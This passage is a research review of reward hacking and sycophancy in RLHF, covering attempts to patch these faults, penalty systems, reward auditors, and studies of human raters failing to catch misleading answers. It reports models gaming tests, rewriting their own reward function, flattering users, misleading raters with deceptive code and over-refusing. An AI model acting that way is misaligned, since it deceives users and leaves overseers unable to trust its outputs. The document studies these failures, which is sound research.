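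Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce social sycophancy with prompts and fine-tuning, but some types did not respond easily. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a later version of the work found that DPO had particular trouble stopping models from accepting users' assumptions. This is partly because of people's preferences. In developers' training datasets, the preferred answers are more validating and more indirect than the rejected ones, so a reward model trained on them still gives higher scores to validation and indirectness after a patch has dealt with open agreement.

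Whether such a patch would increase subtler forms of sycophancy depends on whether they tend to appear in the same answers as the behavior it rewards. Suppose a model tends to soften its corrections, so that answers contradicting the user also contain more reassurance. A patch that rewards contradiction will then increase reassurance too. This would be displacement, but it might not harm users. "That's an easy mistake to make, but the rice isn't safe" is a good answer. Displacement is harmful when the model corrects false claims that users state but goes along with bad plans that they only imply.

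Neither Wei and colleagues nor Papadatos and Freedman checked for this. A direct check would take little work, since it only requires running ELEPHANT's questions and judge on a model before and after the patch. But two of the four behaviours in the table are already at about 90%, so they have little room to rise. A better test would score how strongly an answer validates the user instead of whether it does.

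*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) comes fairly close to this design. It applies ELEPHANT to every released checkpoint of three training pipelines to show at which stage social sycophancy appears. However, each training stage changes many things at once, so comparing stages can't isolate the effect of a single anti-sycophancy patch. Comparisons with the untuned starting models are also difficult because many of their replies are too garbled to score meaningfully, so the study reports rates for coherent and relevant replies separately.

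### Models that stop listening to users who are right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran the test that Wei and colleagues left out. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". The study compared four versions on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first fine-tunes the model on cued prompts, using its own uncued answers as targets. The second pushes the model's internal activations toward what they would be without the cue, and the third does the same for its attention patterns. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the cued letter about as often with the cue as without it.

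All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, as their inventors had reported. To see what happened to right suggestions, the researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a cue naming either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about the same for right and wrong cues, with a difference of −2 to +7 percentage points depending on the method.

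Some arithmetic shows when that is a good trade. Suppose the model alone answers a share k of questions correctly, and users who suggest an answer are right a share u of the time, independently of the model. A wrong suggestion does harm only on questions the model would have got right, which make up k(1 − u) of the total. A right suggestion helps only on questions it would have got wrong, which make up (1 − k)u. If the patch cuts the rate of following by the same amount d in both cases, accuracy changes by

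d × [k(1 − u) − (1 − k)u] = d × (k − u)

The patch therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right more often than its users. With k = 0.7 and d = 0.4, it gains 8 points when users are right half the time and loses 8 points when they are right 90% of the time. It would lower accuracy for a doctor who questions a small model about medicine and raise it for a child who questions a large one about fractions. The original evaluations of all four methods used only wrong suggestions, which sets u to zero, so they could only show a gain.

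This is overcorrection in the sense used earlier. A user's suggestion carries some information about the answer, and the patch discards that information along with the flattery. Gupta and colleagues note that ignoring the cue is the easiest way to satisfy each training objective, and that 80% of their training cues were wrong. For the fine-tuning method, they also tried targets that took the cue's correctness into account, but this mostly weakened the whole patch. The problem isn't confined to very small models, since they cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with an equivalent target and found that these models also agreed less with users who were right.

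The comparison also found a small case of real displacement. After reinforcement learning, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue. A model that strongly favors D seldom follows a cue naming A, B or C, so the usual score for cue following rewarded this habit as if it were resistance to suggestion. The habit accounted for much of the method's apparent advantage on unfamiliar kinds of cue. A tally of the answers would have revealed it.

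### Patches that held only where developers applied them

When a fault persists in cases a patch didn't cover, the patch may have left the model's behavior there unchanged, or it may have made it worse, which would be displacement. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with the unpatched model, because a fault rate of 60% after the patch could be unchanged or up from 40%.

Gupta and colleagues ran a comparison that distinguishes incomplete coverage from displacement. Their training always placed the cue before the question. With the cue moved to the end of the prompt, the methods that act on activations and attention removed less than a tenth of the wrong-cue following on either model. This is incomplete coverage, since the models behaved much as they had before training. The fine-tuned Llama followed wrong cues at the end of the prompt more often than the original model did, and only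 this result looks like displacement.

In both models, a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carry the cue to the answer. Resetting those heads to the values they take without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had mostly reduced how much of the cue's influence passed through these heads, but they still carried some of it, so it isn't surprising that a cue in a position not used in training still worked.

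Experiments on more serious misbehaviour show a similar pattern. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained assistants on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game in harmful ways, beginning with political sycophancy. Learning to game the early tasks made the models more likely to game later ones, and occasionally they rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. Retraining them not to game the early tasks reduced this tampering but did not eliminate it. The retraining therefore had some effect beyond the tasks it covered, whereas tampering should have risen if suppressing sycophancy had pushed the models toward subtler offences.

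Lamparth and colleagues cite a related warning from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts produced good behaviour on chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps by itself. Because the result shows only that the misalignment persisted, not that it grew, this is another failure of coverage. The training still concealed the problem, since a developer who tested only in chat would have believed it solved. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training helped, as one would expect if the original prompts were too narrow.

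Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, seem at first to offer a clearer case of displacement. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 "model organisms", each showing one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the fine-tuning and activation methods that Gupta and colleagues tested. The training usually reduced reward hacking, and two of the methods did so in 80% of runs. But sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and rose more often than it fell.

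Lamparth and colleagues list this result as an earlier case of bias substitution, from before it had that name, but the experiment's design doesn't support that reading very well. Each model organism had one implanted fault, and Africa and Mani compared the rate of that fault before and after training. The models that became more sycophantic had therefore already been trained to be sycophantic, and the drop in reward hacking occurred in different models. No model is known to have replaced reward hacking with sycophancy.

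The experiment shows that a patch can strengthen the fault it was meant to remove. Africa and Mani explain this with a result about methods that generate several answers, score them and keep the best for training. If higher-scoring answers are more often faulty, selection makes the fault more common, and the effect grows with the number of answers. If they are less often faulty, selection makes the fault less common. Consistency training therefore tends to remove brittle habits, which appear in only some samples, and reinforce stable ones, which seem to include sycophancy. In their follow-up tests, however, training on the model's own outputs without selection accounted for much of the fall in the brittle faults.

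They made models sycophantic by training them on maths problems in which the user always proposes the right answer and the model confirms it. The models went on to confirm wrong answers as well. A developer whose patched model had become too contrary might well add examples like these to correct it, and bring back the sycophancy.

### Warmth, length and agreement

Training that doesn't target agreement can still affect it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer style. They used no preference comparisons or reward model. Their rewriting instructions called for reassurance, informal language and a trusted friend's tone, with every factual detail unchanged. The warmer models made more mistakes and, according to Lamparth and colleagues, affirmed users' incorrect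 beliefs roughly 40% more often.

This is good evidence that warmth and agreement are linked inside these models, because training for warmth also increased agreement. The researchers may have partly created the link, since their instructions also asked for replies that validate the user's feelings, and a model could easily extend that to validating beliefs. Either way, if a developer patches sycophancy and then trains the model to be warmer after complaints that it is cold, they can expect some of the sycophancy to return.

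The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. This fits a correlation Lamparth and colleagues found in answers to Reddit posts, where answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for differences between models and between posts. The gap falls to 73 characters when controlling only for differences between models, and two of the eight models did not show the pattern.

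The separate yes-or-no verdicts had no reliable link with length, but they record only what a model decided when forced to choose. They are not direct evidence about the full replies, which are what the researchers measured for length and what matters for a length penalty. The verdicts agreed with the labels on the full replies only 72% of the time. A model may say in one word that the poster is in the wrong and then, in a full reply, find reasons to excuse them.

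Applying the earlier rule for small patches to this correlation gives a rough forecast. About 39% of the answers endorsed the poster, so the covariance between endorsement and length is at most 0.39 × 0.61 × 125, or about 30 characters. With β = 1, a mild penalty of 0.1 points per 100 characters would then raise the endorsement rate by up to 3 percentage points. The shorter answers would probably leave out the other person's point of view. Lamparth and colleagues cite exploratory work by Cheng's group in which sycophantic answers mentioned that view less often, and omitting it is an easy way to save words. Readers who had heard only their own account would have trouble noticing the omission, so this is one of the more plausible ways that patching a visible exploit could lead to a subtle one.

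This prediction is still based on a correlation. Nobody trained a model on these posts, the answers came from eight finished models rather than from one policy about to be patched, and the rule covers only small penalties. Lamparth and colleagues saw no reliable change in sycophancy in their length-penalty experiment, but they measured only one form of it, caving under pushback.

Lamparth and colleagues, however, describe work by Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that a reward model represents padding and sycophancy in nearly the same way internally, and that training a policy to exploit either one also increased the other. A length penalty might reduce sycophancy in such a policy. The measured effect also depends on how sycophancy is defined. ELEPHANT counts hedged language as a way of avoiding a challenge to the user. Because hedges take up words, a length penalty could improve a model's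 score on that behaviour while making the model more overconfident and more inclined to take the user's side.

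## Experiments that keep patching as new exploits appear

In the experiments described so far, developers chose a patch before training and left it in place. A fixed patch does nothing about another exploit that the policy finds halfway through a run. Some newer systems look for exploits while the policy trains and penalize them as they spread. These systems also record which exploits appeared after which patches, and when, so researchers can check fairly directly whether each new exploit is subtler than the last.

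### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues built such a system, Dynalize, which keeps an ordinary reward model as the main signal and adds a list of penalties that changes during the run. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's latest answers, two for each of 16 prompts, along with each answer's score and a label showing whether that score was above or below the prompt's average. The researchers ask the language model only for faults in the high-scoring answers, because the reward model already discourages whatever the low-scoring ones do.

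The model describes each fault in a sentence or two. Dynalize keeps the fault only if it appears in answers to at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. The list grows by at most one penalty per round. A smaller language model, the judge, then compares every answer with the whole list, and the policy trains on

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

An answer that scores 1.0 and triggers four penalties ends up with −1.0. The system drops a penalty if, at any step, none of the sampled answers triggers it.

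The researchers tested Dynalize on two tasks, training an open model for 200 steps on each. In counselling, the policy writes the next reply to a patient, and the reward model predicts which reply clinical psychologists would prefer. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model predicts readers' preferences. The researchers tracked quality separately from the reward, using two benchmarks graded by language models. MindEval rates conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

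| Task | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept climbing while the benchmark score rose and then fell, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked higher and fell less afterwards.

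The unpenalized policies also became repetitive. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under Dynalize, the "Okay" opening spread just as fast until a penalty targeted it.

### How much the penalties achieved

GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also graded both benchmarks. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations. The late advantage was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as grader, and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two. They did not repeat this check for creative writing, so part of that gain may come from how GLM 5.2 grades stories.

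About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. The score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose from 3.54 to 3.73. The penalties mostly target formulaic writing, so one would expect them to help on this criterion.

A developer could also stop the unpenalized run at its peak. Late in training, the penalized run scored 0.15 points higher than that checkpoint overall, 0.07 higher on clinical accuracy and 0.03 higher on the therapeutic relationship. This comparison is demanding, since a developer would need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop, but it gives a better idea of what longer training with penalties gained.

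The experiment lacked two useful controls. One would apply all the penalties from the first step, to show whether discovering them during training matters. The other would use a plain length penalty, since the unpenalized replies were also longer. In one conversation, a patient said that his irritation "kinda took over". The unpenalized policy recapped his week, reminded him of a family brunch and proposed three exercises, while the penalized policy asked what he had done as the irritation built up. A length penalty might have produced a similar reply, though earlier experiments suggest it could also have reduced accuracy.

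### Whether the exploits grew subtler

The counselling run produced 20 penalties. The table groups them by the behaviour they describe and gives the training step at which each was added.

| Behaviour | Steps |
|---|---|
| Unrequested explanations of why a technique or topic matters | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
| Overloaded or over-elaborate questions | 15, 37, 97 |
| Filler, asides and comments on the conversation itself | 47, 62, 152 |
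| Repeating the patient's words back at length | 30, 117 |
| Hedging | 87, 112 |
| Reassurance that an exercise will be easy | 167, 182 |
| Telling patients what they have realized, or turning to the future unprompted | 5, 72 |
| Over-detailed instructions | 187 |

Padding kept coming back. Of the 20 penalty descriptions, 14 explicitly mention added length, seven in the first ten and seven in the last ten. The penalty added at step 102, against unprompted lectures, also concerns length on any ordinary reading, which makes 15.

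The five penalties against unrequested explanations are close to what we would expect from Arbital's nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. The first covers scientific background added to a simple assignment. Later ones cover the mechanism behind a suggested exercise, the importance of a symptom, and a narrative that leads up to a proposal. The policy may have kept finding variants that fell just outside the wording of the last penalty. Or the system, which drops a penalty after one step without a match in the sample, may have dropped one too early, and the old habit then returned. In either case, the later explanations were as easy to notice as the first.

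The least conspicuous behaviours came early. The first penalty, at step 5, covers replies that tell patients what insight they have reached before they have said anything like it. A patient could easily mistake this for empathy. The late penalties cover reassurance and long instructions, which any reader can spot.

Creative writing shows no trend either. Its 15 penalties start with dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself (step 10) and stray fragments of garbled text (step 15). One at step 135 covers a twist revealing that a character's harmful act was secretly noble, which takes some literary judgement to recognize as a gimmick. The last two, at steps 175 and 180, are for padding again.

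These records are weak evidence about exploits that are hard to see. The model that writes the penalties was given length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as examples of typical faults, so it was likely to find them. Its instructions also require that a judge can tell whether a fault is present from one reply and its conversation. This excludes selective framing that shows up only across many replies, and it excludes an invented fact unless the judge knows the fact is false. An exploit that both language models miss never reaches the list of penalties, however common it becomes.

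The penalties might also encourage a subtler fault. The two against hedging cover phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", described in the first as making a reply less direct and confident. A policy can avoid the half-point penalty by stating its guess about a patient's feelings as fact. Ratings for clinical accuracy and ethical conduct both rose, which is evidence against serious harm, but nobody measured how confident the replies sounded. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor can make its misbehaviour harder to see, and Baldo and colleagues did not test for this.

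### Retraining the reward model on its own exploits

Baldo and colleagues also asked whether better training data would have removed the need for penalties. They built about 15,000 new pairs from replies in the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model.

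The new reward model's accuracy on the researchers' test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, but this accuracy is a poor guide to how an optimized policy will behave. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. Dynalize found 15 penalties in a run with this reward model, which the researchers call mostly different from the first 20. The table compares the descriptions.

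| Relation to the first list | Penalties with the retrained reward model |
|---|---|
| Close match (6) | Explaining the clinical rationale; restating the patient's words (two penalties); multiple-choice questions; several questions at once (two penalties) |
| Partial overlap (4) | Interpreting beyond the patient's words; opening with an interpretation; long hypothetical scenarios; prescribing a detailed plan |
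| No counterpart (5) | Ultra-short replies; generic sign-offs; praising the patient's insight as "useful"; asking about an exercise the patient has not yet done; abstract questions |

"Mostly different" is therefore true only if the partial overlaps count as different. Retraining also failed to stop some of the exploits it targeted. The policy still asked several questions at once and repeated patients' words back to them, although the new pairs should have marked both as faults.

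Attributing the new behaviours to the patch requires knowing how much the list changes between runs with the same reward model. The researchers didn't repeat the first run, but they did use the original reward model in a run where the policy held several turns of conversation with a simulated patient. Of the 13 penalties from that run, five closely match the first list, four partly overlap with it and four are new. The list changed about as much with the original reward model as with the retrained one, so the change alone is poor evidence of displacement. Two of the new penalties in the multi-turn run are against undeserved praise, so the original reward model probably rewarded praise too.

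The penalized behaviors most likely to be real side effects of patching are ultra-short replies, such as answering a patient with the single word "Night.", and generic sign-offs. Most penalties on the first list concern padding, so the clean reply in a new pair would usually have been the shorter one. A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could easily learn to prefer brevity in general. If so, the patch overcorrected and replaced one visible exploit with another.

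The way the researchers built the pairs may also have preserved exploits they had not found. They picked preferred replies partly for their high scores under the flawed reward model. If that model rewarded a fault missing from the list, the fault would have been common among the preferred replies, and the new model would have learned to reward it too. Having psychologists choose between the clean replies would have avoided this but cost much more.

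### Searching for exploits before training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for exploits before the real training run begins. They train two models against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a policy that learns to earn high scores while escaping detection, and the Auditor is a small classifier that learns to tell its exploits from good answers. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on

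reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, an answer that the Auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its score, and one rated 20% keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues compared this method with several general remedies, which don't target a single named bias. An ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained reward models. Adversarial training, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2025, generates answers on which an ensemble disagrees and retrains the reward model on them. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation to remove details that don't help predict preferences. Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which resembles the retraining test in counselling. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They ran a separate experiment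 for each exploit, and the helpfulness scores come from the sycophancy experiment.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No patch | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adversarial training | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% |
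| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

Every remedy reduced every exploit, but all except the Auditor lowered helpfulness by 6 to 14 points. The same team developed the Auditor and ran all the competing methods, and the team's main results have no error bars.

Ensembles have had modest results because averaging reward models doesn't remove the biases they share. Suppose each model's score is the true quality, plus a bias shared by all the models, plus an independent error. Averaging n models divides the variance of the independent errors by n but leaves the shared bias unchanged. Models trained on the same comparisons will share many biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) had already concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Beigi and colleagues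 attribute the limits of adversarial training to the same problem, because a shared bias doesn't make the models' scores differ.

The Auditor paper says the Auditor outperforms the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen during this stage, so it is also a one-time fix. Its advantage may instead come from reading activations. Among answers with similarly high scores, the reward model gave genuine answers an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89. GPT-4, which judged only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. A system like Dynalize, whose language model reads only text and scores, might therefore miss exploits that an Auditor could catch.

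In all six combinations, patching one exploit also reduced another that the patch did not target, which is the opposite of displacement. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens and the gaming of code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%. One trained on length cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. These results fit the group's finding, mentioned earlier for padding and sycophancy, that learning one exploit can strengthen another. A Hacker trained only to game code tests also became more sycophantic, with its rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%.

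The result covers three well-known exploits, and confidence is not one of them. The Auditor also learns what a genuine answer looks like from answers that raters preferred. The researchers checked those answers against a measure of correctness for each task. Open-ended tasks such as counselling have no such measure, so an answer that fooled the raters would count as genuine.

### Choosing which bias to repair

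A more modest approach keeps a set of repairs and selects among them for each new dataset. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Each edit works much like Fein and colleagues' direction removal, but changes the weights of the reward model's final layer instead of the representation of each answer. At an edit strength λ of 1, the score no longer depends on the attribute's direction, and larger values reverse the dependence. For each attribute, the method picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than two percentage points. Given a new dataset, it combines up to four edits, favouring attributes that strongly influence the scores there, and doesn't need to know which answers people preferred.

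Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy by 6.9 to 18.0 points on three tests of bias. The largest gain came on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and as heavily formatted. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, so the test can't detect overcorrection. For one reward model, the method set λ to 1.5 for length on this test, which by itself would turn a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones half as strong.

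The training experiment is more informative. Liu and colleagues trained each of two small policies twice, once with the original reward model and once with the edited one, and kept everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
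| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Shorter answers did not come with more flattery, and quality held steady or improved slightly. The sycophancy figures rest on only a few answers, since 4% of 100 prompts is four. A test of displacement needs this kind of paired design. Liu and colleagues also asked the judge to flag claims stated more confidently than the evidence supports, but they don't report the results. They presumably have them, and publishing the rates would show whether the edited reward models made these policies more overconfident, as a strong length penalty did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

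The method has no edit for anything outside its seven attributes, such as invented supporting details.

### When only the good answers carry the bias

All of these remedies need some way to tell a bias from real quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested what happens when the policy's own answers make that very hard. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI", often for no reason, or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 compared the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mostly preferred the good ones. In a check with human raters, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 1.3%.

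A reward model fitted to these comparisons therefore gave higher scores to answers that mentioned "AI". PPO training then raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. The researchers repeated this training with InfoRM and two other reward models designed to resist exploitation, WARM and RRM. WARM averages the weights of several reward models that share a starting point, and RRM adds artificial comparisons meant to separate relevant content from irrelevant features.

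| Reward model | Highest share of answers with the bias | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

Reward models that amplified the bias less also improved the answers less. Under best-of-n selection, the three reward models were nearly identical, and all favoured the keyword.

Hahm and colleagues also tested the most common form of repeated patching, in which developers collect new comparisons from the latest policy, refit the reward model and train again. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much more slowly in the fifth. By then nearly all the new answers contained the keyword, so the comparisons no longer linked the keyword to winning. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

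This trade-off follows partly from the formula for the trained policy, which only reweights answers the starting model already writes. If almost every good answer has the bias, no reward can select many good answers without it. Four independent reward models that penalized the keyword still amplified it under best-of-n selection, because the answers containing it were better. A named, Dynalize-style penalty would detect the keyword easily, but at first it would mostly push the policy toward the poor answers. To fix this, a developer has to train the policy to write good answers without the bias.

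The researchers built this link between bias and quality on purpose, and they say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training. The bias can grow even when the link is weaker than in their main experiment. When the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 tripled the share with the keyword, from 11% to 33%. When the two types were equally good, the bias did not grow. Answer length often has this weaker kind of link to quality.

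The same procedure also amplified political propaganda and the promotion of brands such as Nike and Tesla. A reader who sees one answer recommending Nike shoes has little reason to suspect a pattern. A judge that checks one reply at a time, as Dynalize's does, has the same problem unless someone has already noticed the pattern across many answers and written a penalty for it.

### Replacing the reward model with a rubric

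For open-ended tasks, some developers replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model check each answer against it. Because the criteria are explicit, a developer can see what training rewards and change it without collecting new comparisons. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought of. They cite Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on reward hacking with rubrics, and Yang and colleagues (2026), who propose a method called rubric dropout to reduce it.

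Dynalize's penalties are a rubric made up only of faults, so its list has the same gap, though the effects differ. A pure rubric gives no credit for a quality that nobody listed, so the policy may let that quality decline. Dynalize's reward model may still give credit for that quality, but it also keeps rewarding any unlisted fault.

Both lists are hard to write well, even for experts. In a study that Baldo and colleagues cite, psychiatrists who had calibrated a shared rubric for rating language models' responses still agreed poorly. If specialists can't agree on whether a reply has a fault, a penalty for that fault will partly reflect the preferences of whichever model is judging.

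## Studies of what human raters fail to notice

Patching makes exploits subtler only if people miss the new exploit more often than they missed the old one. Testing this requires showing people answers with known faults and counting how many they catch. Some studies have done this with assertive wording, persuasive wrong answers and misleading omissions. None of the studies below tested all four of padding, flattery, overconfidence and selective framing on the same raters, so any ranking of the four combines results from different people and tasks.

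### Assertive wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people find in it. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simpler or more complex language, and a baseline set had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked each text for several kinds of error, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused the request.

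| Instructed tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowdworkers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

As the tone of the texts became more assertive, crowdworkers flagged fewer factual errors, while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers flagged errors at a little over half the researchers' rate in cautious texts and at less than a tenth of it in assertive texts. They were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of texts at a median rate above £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes on each pair.

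The researchers' figures come from about 60 texts per setting, so the difference in true errors between cautious and assertive texts could be due to chance. Hosking and colleagues also found that cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' figures are less subject to chance because they come from about 300 texts per setting. They show that people judge assertive texts to be more accurate, whether or not they are.

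Crowdworkers flagged repetition in assertive texts far less often than the researchers did, even though spotting it takes no outside knowledge. The researchers flagged it in 10.5% of these texts, which is only about six, so the result needs replicating. If it holds, an assertive tone also hides faults that anyone could see, and a policy that starts to sound more confident after a length penalty could keep some of its padding without raters objecting.

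Raters' general impression of a text may affect their other judgements of it. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these texts as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A confident tone could create a good impression and so make a text seem more factual.

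Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score (0.68). In the earlier experiment of 900 texts, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed with one another more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The over-cautious refusals that appeared after a length penalty in one training experiment are therefore among the easiest exploits for a rater to catch.

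### Wrong answers that people accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with checkable answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program.

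For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs by writing a few simple tests of their own.

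The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes per program. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the policy before or after RLHF, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
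|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. Raters evaluating the policy trained with the task-specific reward model did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original policy's, so they had not put in less effort.

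The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that raters became more likely to accept failures on the same questions. In programming, the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote. The trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test the rater wrote, and they were harder to read because they had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions. One program passed all four of its rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

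Among these studies, this result comes closest to the popular worry that patches push models toward subtler exploits. The programming reward penalized any fault that a simple test exposes, much as a patch penalizes an exploit that developers have noticed, and many of the remaining faults were ones that simple tests miss. But no developer added a patch, and the study compared the trained model only with one that had not yet gone through RLHF.

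Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness and showed raters 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and raters accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. So the harm probably came from the flaws in the reward, not from optimization alone. Developers can't train directly on correctness for advice or creative writing.

### A dispute over the training set-up

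*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in Wen's code. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. When Chandna's group reran the original training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

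Wen's group replied that these limits imitate real supervision, in which raters can't check long sources. This reply has some merit, since people can't read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But Chandna's group points out that the original paper never mentions the limits and presents its set-up as standard practice.

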